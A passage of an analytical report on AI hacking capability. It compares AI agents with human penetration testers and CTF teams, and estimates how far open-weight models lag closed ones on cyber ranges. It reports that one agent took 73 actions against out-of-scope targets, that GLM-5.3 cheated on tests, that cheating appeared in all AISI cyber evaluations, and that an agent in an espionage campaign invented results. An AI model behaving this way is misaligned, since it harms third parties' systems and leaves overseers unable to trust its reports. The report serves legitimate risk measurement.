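*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 trial with a newer model and a larger group of people. The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one in each pair who could use an AI model. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network. Only the outer part of the network was reachable from outside.

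The AI was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues also ran this setup once without a person, with the same time limit and permitted targets. They scored findings by severity alone, on the same 1-to-8 scale as the ARTEMIS study.

| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
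| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Best score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got findings on the internal network | 3 | 13 | No |
| Actions against forbidden targets | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The agent scored 76 points, nearly three times the average of the 20 people working without AI. The published averages imply that it beat at least 16 of them. The 20 people scored 535 points in total, with a median of 13, and the best tester scored 158 of those points. Given these figures, at most four people, including the best tester, could have scored 76 or more.

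The best person scored more than twice as much as the agent. This comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because it sets one run against the highest of 20 results. If Yu and colleagues had run the agent 20 times, its best score would probably have been higher than 76.

The agent earned many of its points from a large number of less serious findings. Its average finding was worth 3.5 points, compared with 4.8 for people without AI. It also never got past the outer part of the network, while 16 people did, 3 without AI and 13 with it. A client who wanted to know whether an intruder could reach internal systems would have learned more from any of those 16 people than from the agent, despite its high score.

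The strongest models might have got in where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed. It was not one of the leading models of late 2026, and Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it would do authorised security work without frequent refusals. The Astra models' success on AISI's Zero Energy range does not show whether they could have got in, because they started with more access than AISI had intended.

The agent took 73 actions against targets outside the permitted scope, while the 20 people without AI took eight in total. Yu and colleagues counted these actions separately and did not deduct points for them. In paid work, such actions could break the contract or disrupt someone else's systems. No entrant in the ARTEMIS study went out of scope, so agents don't always do this, but a researcher was watching those agents throughout.

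The human baseline may have been low. The median tester without AI made only two valid findings in eight hours, whereas every professional in the ARTEMIS study made at least three in up to ten hours. The two studies used different networks, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But Yu and colleagues recruited publicly and paid 1,000 yuan (roughly $140), which would probably attract few leading professionals.

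The evidence that AI helps people is stronger than the evidence about the agent alone, because AI access was assigned at random and the comparison covered 20 pairs of testers, while the agent was tested in only one run. The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials. Even so, the people without AI found 16 flaws that nobody with AI found, 11 of them of high or critical severity.

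### Contests where people use AI too

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, which compared 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the best human-only team solved all 36 and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

That result may simply reflect the number of human-only teams, which was eight times the number of AI-assisted ones. Even if AI made no difference, the best team would have been human-only about 89% of the time. Comparing the top 5% of each group is less affected by this imbalance, and in that comparison the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 1.69 times the rate of the human-only teams. They were also about four times as fast on the challenges they solved.

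Across all teams, Hack The Box reports a solve rate 3.2 times as high with AI. This figure averages the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that almost nobody solved counts as much as any other. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The average ratio is 3, but the AI-assisted teams' overall solve rate is only about 2.1 times as high. Among teams that solved at least one NeuroGrid challenge, the average solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

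The teams also chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill. It is also unclear how much the people in the AI-assisted teams contributed. One entrant, 0ca (2025), describes in *Neurogrid CTF* an agent that won 38 of 45 flags. Its owner solved nothing by hand and only restarted the agent or encouraged it when it gave up.

Since then, it has become harder to find contestants who work without AI. Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's main 2026 competition for companies used AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025, though the organisers had also changed the challenges. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a similar change at BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco, where only the winning team came close to solving everything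 in 2025 and sixteen teams did in 2026.

A place in a contest therefore depends heavily on who else entered and what tools they used. Three results show how much it can vary:

- **A small university contest, November 2025:** a team using an AI agent came first with 215 points, ahead of human teams with 205 and 200, as *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports. Only 22 teams solved anything.
- **A 24-hour campus contest:** the best autonomous agent would have come second, after about four hours and at a cost of $95.32, according to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). The challenges were new, so the agent could not have memorised solutions, and the people it competed with had AI assistance.
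- **The final of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, July 2026:** an AI entrant came 18th, as 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reported. Twenty teams had qualified from a field of 3,333 people, according to 박 (2026), in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*.

The Codegate result, the most recent of the three, looks the worst for AI, but the opponents were far stronger than in the other two. The autonomous entrant lost to expert teams that also used AI, and according to the report on the final, the winning strategy combined several models. The result therefore does not show how the entrant would have done against the same experts without AI.

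### A typical professional, the best one present, and a team with months

By late 2025, AI agents had reached the level of a typical professional, at least at finding flaws in a network within about ten hours. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat half of the professionals on the university network, and the version that used several models beat all but one. The 2026 trial supports this, though its testers were probably less skilled. In both cases the agent needed someone to supervise it or check its reports, which a good professional mostly does not need.

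The evidence does not show that an agent can beat the best human participant. The top professional beat ARTEMIS, and the top tester without AI beat the DeepSeek agent by a wide margin. The win at the small university contest is an exception, but it was narrow and came against a modest field.

These results are probably out of date for the strongest models. None of the trials that disclose their models used Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GPT-6 Astra is about as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is ahead of the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARTEMIS finished 16 points short of first place with much older models, so a current model in the same scaffold would very likely have a good chance of winning. But nobody has published such a rerun, and the university has since fixed the flaws.

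No study has directly tested agents against a specialist team with months to prepare. Short trials may favour agents, since real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks and the professionals in the ARTEMIS study were still finding flaws late in their ten hours. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes. ARTEMIS kept going for the full time, but that does not show what it would have found in a second week.

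Pwn2Own, a contest in which teams attack current products, gives some idea of what specialists can do. Teams know the targets in advance and prepare their attacks before the contest. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that researchers demonstrated 47 zero-days in May 2026 and won $1,298,250, an average of about $27,600 per zero-day. The DEVCORE team won with twice as many points as the runner-up. The results do not separate people's work from that of any AI tools they used, so they are not a purely human baseline.

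GPT-6 Astra did similar work when it attacked a browser and an operating system, but OpenAI did not give a human team the same targets. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK and the Astra models' success on Zero Energy suggest that models can sometimes find weaknesses that specialists miss. But the specialists in both cases had a different task from the models, because they were defending and had to find every weakness, while the models needed to find only one.

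## How soon other models catch up

Another way to measure a lead is by how long other developers take to match it. Open-weight models matter most here, because anyone can download, run and modify them. Once an open-weight model matches the hacking ability of a leading closed model, attackers can use that ability without a developer monitoring them, and nobody can withdraw the model.

A tester measures the delay by finding the older closed model that got the same score on the same test and counting the months between the two release dates. If an open-weight model released in June matches a closed model released in February, the delay is four months. This method avoids two of the main weaknesses of time horizons because it doesn't require a trend line or estimates of how long tasks take people.

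Its own weakness is that closed models come out at intervals, so an exact match is rare. Suppose the June model scores a little higher than the February one and much lower than the next closed model, which came out in April. The delay is then between two and four months, and the scores can't narrow it further.

### From 6–10 months to 4–7

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber. In its earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

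The two ends of the newer estimate come from different kinds of test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February, at all four difficulty levels of AISI's short CTF-style tasks. On AISI's cyber ranges, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. But a real intrusion is more like a range than a short task, so the seven-month figure may better measure how far GLM-5.2 lagged at carrying out whole attacks.

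AISI also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. It matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, which put it five months behind. On the range The Last Ones, it was more than seven months behind, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. AISI's estimate is for the best open-weight model at the time, and others were further behind.

The evidence that the delay has shrunk is fairly weak, because the newer estimate comes from two models and its range overlaps with the older one. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before the April jump, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

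Both open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a range attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. With the same amount of money instead, the open-weight models could have worked for longer or tried more often, and the delay might have been shorter. But GLM-5.2's stall suggests that extra tokens don't always help.

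Other groups have found similar delays. Lyptus Research estimated in April that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also found that models' time horizons had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open model's time horizon was about half the best closed model's.

Epoch AI estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is 6–7 months behind in cyber. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry derives this figure from the group's index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October 2026 and also lists a May estimate that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind in general ability since January. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that open-weight models lag further in cyber than in general ability.

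Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as closer to the leaders than its score on Epoch AI's index suggests. On 29 September, less than six months after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the index, five points below Mythos Preview and two below GPT-5.5. It can apparently do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but not as well. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells closed models and presents their safeguards as an advantage.

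There is separate evidence that GLM-5.3 can write exploits for current software. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

GLM-5.3's scores may be somewhat too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions in some of Irregular's tests. Undetected cheating raises a model's score and makes its delay look shorter. But AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so the closed models' scores may be too high as well.

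### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

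K3 was further behind at writing exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The leading models ran code of their choice through an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while K3 did so through none.

These gaps in score are large, but K3 was only a few months behind on the range. It did slightly better than Opus 4.6, a closed model from five months earlier that averaged 16 steps, and worse than the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a closed model from three months earlier that averaged 22. K3 looked so far behind in July mainly because the closed models had improved so much since April.

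Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give two reasons for caution about the comparison. K3's overall rating came from ExploitBench alone, so it was quite uncertain. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they did not compare K3 with the versions customers can use. For an attacker with no special access, K3 may have been closer to the best available model than the scores suggest.

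The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain K3's weakness at exploits. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer that distilled Claude would collect few examples of advanced attacks. This would also explain why open-weight models lag further in cyber than in general ability. It remains a hypothesis because the institutes tested only K3's abilities and did not examine how Moonshot had trained it.

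Moonshot's next model did much better. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new ranges, which have stronger defences than the old ones. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
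|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed once | Came close |
| Zero Energy | Not completed | Not completed |

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same scaffold and had no internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but did not need to modify K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks.

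Ten attempts are too few to establish that the models are equally good. If Mythos 5 could complete Doing Life 40% of the time and K3.1 Pro only 20%, K3.1 Pro would still match or beat Mythos 5 about 22% of the time when each made ten attempts. Neither model completed Zero Energy, but this is little evidence that they are equal, because one could be much better than the other and still fail. K3.1 Pro's result on the harder version of Doing Life makes it less likely that the model is far behind.

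The delay was about four months if we count from Mythos 5's release in June to Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in October, and about five if we count to November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. November is the better date for judging when Moonshot lost control of how people use the model.

The measured delay also depends on the choice of Mythos 5 for the comparison. Mythos Preview came out two months earlier and was only modestly worse on the benchmarks Epoch AI gathered. If it would also have matched K3.1 Pro on the new ranges, the delay to the published weights would be about seven months. Either way, the delay is within or close to AISI's July estimate, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

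A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten on Doing Life would spend about $140 per success.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, can complete the Zero Energy range, but K3.1 Pro cannot. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, the first of them should complete it between January and April 2027. According to Martin, the NCSC similarly expects open-weight models to match today's leading closed models sometime in 2027.

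### Why a delay is not a lead over trend

A lead over trend compares a closed model with a line fitted to earlier models, while a delay compares it with a later model. The lead depends on how unusual the closed model was. The delay also depends on how quickly other developers improve, and nobody can know it until one of them catches up.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. The trend line passes through the best models of each period, and open-weight models were already 4 to 7 months behind those. Adding the two gaps, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027, if they had continued at the old pace.

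K3.1 Pro, whose weights were available in November 2026, did about as well on AISI's new ranges as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Open-weight models therefore seem to have made their own jump, with roughly the same lag behind closed models as before. This makes the April results look more like an early sign of progress that other developers could also make than the result of something peculiar to Anthropic or OpenAI.

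However, that argument combines two kinds of test. Epoch AI measured the lead on an index made up mostly of exploit benchmarks, and AISI measured the delay on ranges. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model in October was still below Mythos Preview. The lead is also uncertain. If it was three months, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, and open-weight models were four months behind, an open-weight model would have reached Mythos Preview's level in November even at the old pace.

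A steady delay also does not mean that openly available ability has stopped rising. If open-weight models are always D months behind, then

open-weight level today = closed level D months ago

If open-weight models stay five months behind the best closed models and time horizons double every 4.7 months, open-weight models would have a little under half the time horizon of the best closed models. Both horizons would grow about sixfold a year.

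If horizons instead doubled every three months and the delay stayed at five months, the open-weight models' horizon would be less than a third of the closed models'. Open-weight models would improve faster than before but fall further behind in ability. For an organisation that has to keep attackers out, the rising level of ability matters more than the constant delay, because the organisation has the same few months to prepare for a larger increase each time.

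### Can a good scaffold make up for a weaker model?

Comparing models may be misleading if an attacker's success depends as much on the scaffold as on the model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, makes this argument using the firm's Cyber Weapon Index. Booz Allen had 18 models attack a test network and search programs for flaws, without a scaffold, and averaged their scores on the two tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, and Booz Allen judged only Claude Mythos able to carry out a whole attack. But when Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet an attack scaffold, Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos.

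According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Booz Allen itself considers the ranking the wrong takeaway from the study. The firm also has a commercial interest, since it launched the index together with a product for defending against autonomous attackers. It gives no score with its claim about Sonnet.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) offers better-documented support. It argues that offensive capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test together, so restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient. In one experiment, the researchers planted nine flaws in a program. A very small model found all nine when it worked inside a system with hand-built parts. Without those parts, it found none by a strict standard and two by a looser one. The paper also cites a benchmark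 of 89 computer tasks on which the same model passed between 20% and 80%, depending on the scaffold.

The university trial of ARTEMIS also suggests that the scaffold matters, since GPT-5 came seventh in one scaffold and last in another. But these results don't show that a scaffold can replace a strong model on the hardest tasks. In the experiment with the small model, people had built much of the necessary knowledge into the system, and the flaws were planted.

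Booz Allen's own results also suggest a limit to how far scaffolds can close the gap. Most models easily found a planted flaw, but nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large program. Only Anthropic's best models recognised the problem, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. Booz Allen used a scaffold to close the gap in taking over a network, which is a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every run of AISI's Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra completed every one that ran to the end.

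So the objection affects the meaning of the delay more than its size. AISI gives open-weight and closed models the same simple scaffold, and a better one available to everyone might raise both scores and leave the delay unchanged. But defenders mainly want to know when attackers will be able to do what a closed model did in a particular test. An open-weight model with a better scaffold could reach that point sooner than the measured delay suggests, though how much sooner is unclear. Booz Allen acknowledges that it doesn't know how Chinese and open-weight models would do with the best scaffolds. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

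In September, Booz Allen predicted that within six months most models would be able to carry out a whole attack. An update from Booz Allen (2026) reported that three of the 30 models then in the index could do so by 28 October. Some models refused to attack, so the count doesn't measure ability alone. The highest score for a Chinese model attacking the network had risen from 47 to 70, while the highest American score was still 86. The gap may have narrowed partly because the new leader, Claude Opus 5, took full control of the network in every attempt and had little left to gain.

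### What attackers have used so far

The NCSC's report of 24 November on the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September suggests that real attackers use cheap open models and commercial ones reached through illicitly resold access. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, adds that the damage ranged from outages to compromised systems. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The attacks also left many traces for defenders to notice, which fits GPT-6 Astra's weak scores for avoiding detection.

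Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the record number of flaws that software makers were fixing, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements are compatible, because attackers could use AI much more often while still relying on old weaknesses instead of many of the flaws that AI had recently found. Reports of incidents since September may also have taken weeks to reach the agency.

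The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui said at a November conference that many use older models with weak safeguards, such as those from DeepSeek. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the model only rudimentary instructions, and it found and used a way in within 90 minutes. The attack supports the argument about scaffolds, since a good one let the attacker get results from a model well below the frontier. Anthropic similarly found, in cases where its models were misused, that the scaffolding attackers had built was a more lasting sign of a high-risk group than the techniques they used.

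Some attackers use commercial models instead of waiting for open-weight models to catch up. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. Attackers can also use resold access to commercial models, as long as they can get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

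Attackers who do rely on open-weight models also take time to adopt new ones, which adds to the delay. An attacker using DeepSeek V4-Pro in November 2026 would have had about the same ability on AISI's short tasks as one using Claude Opus 4.5, which was then a year old. K3.1 Pro's weights came out only that month, so they can't explain a rise that began in September.
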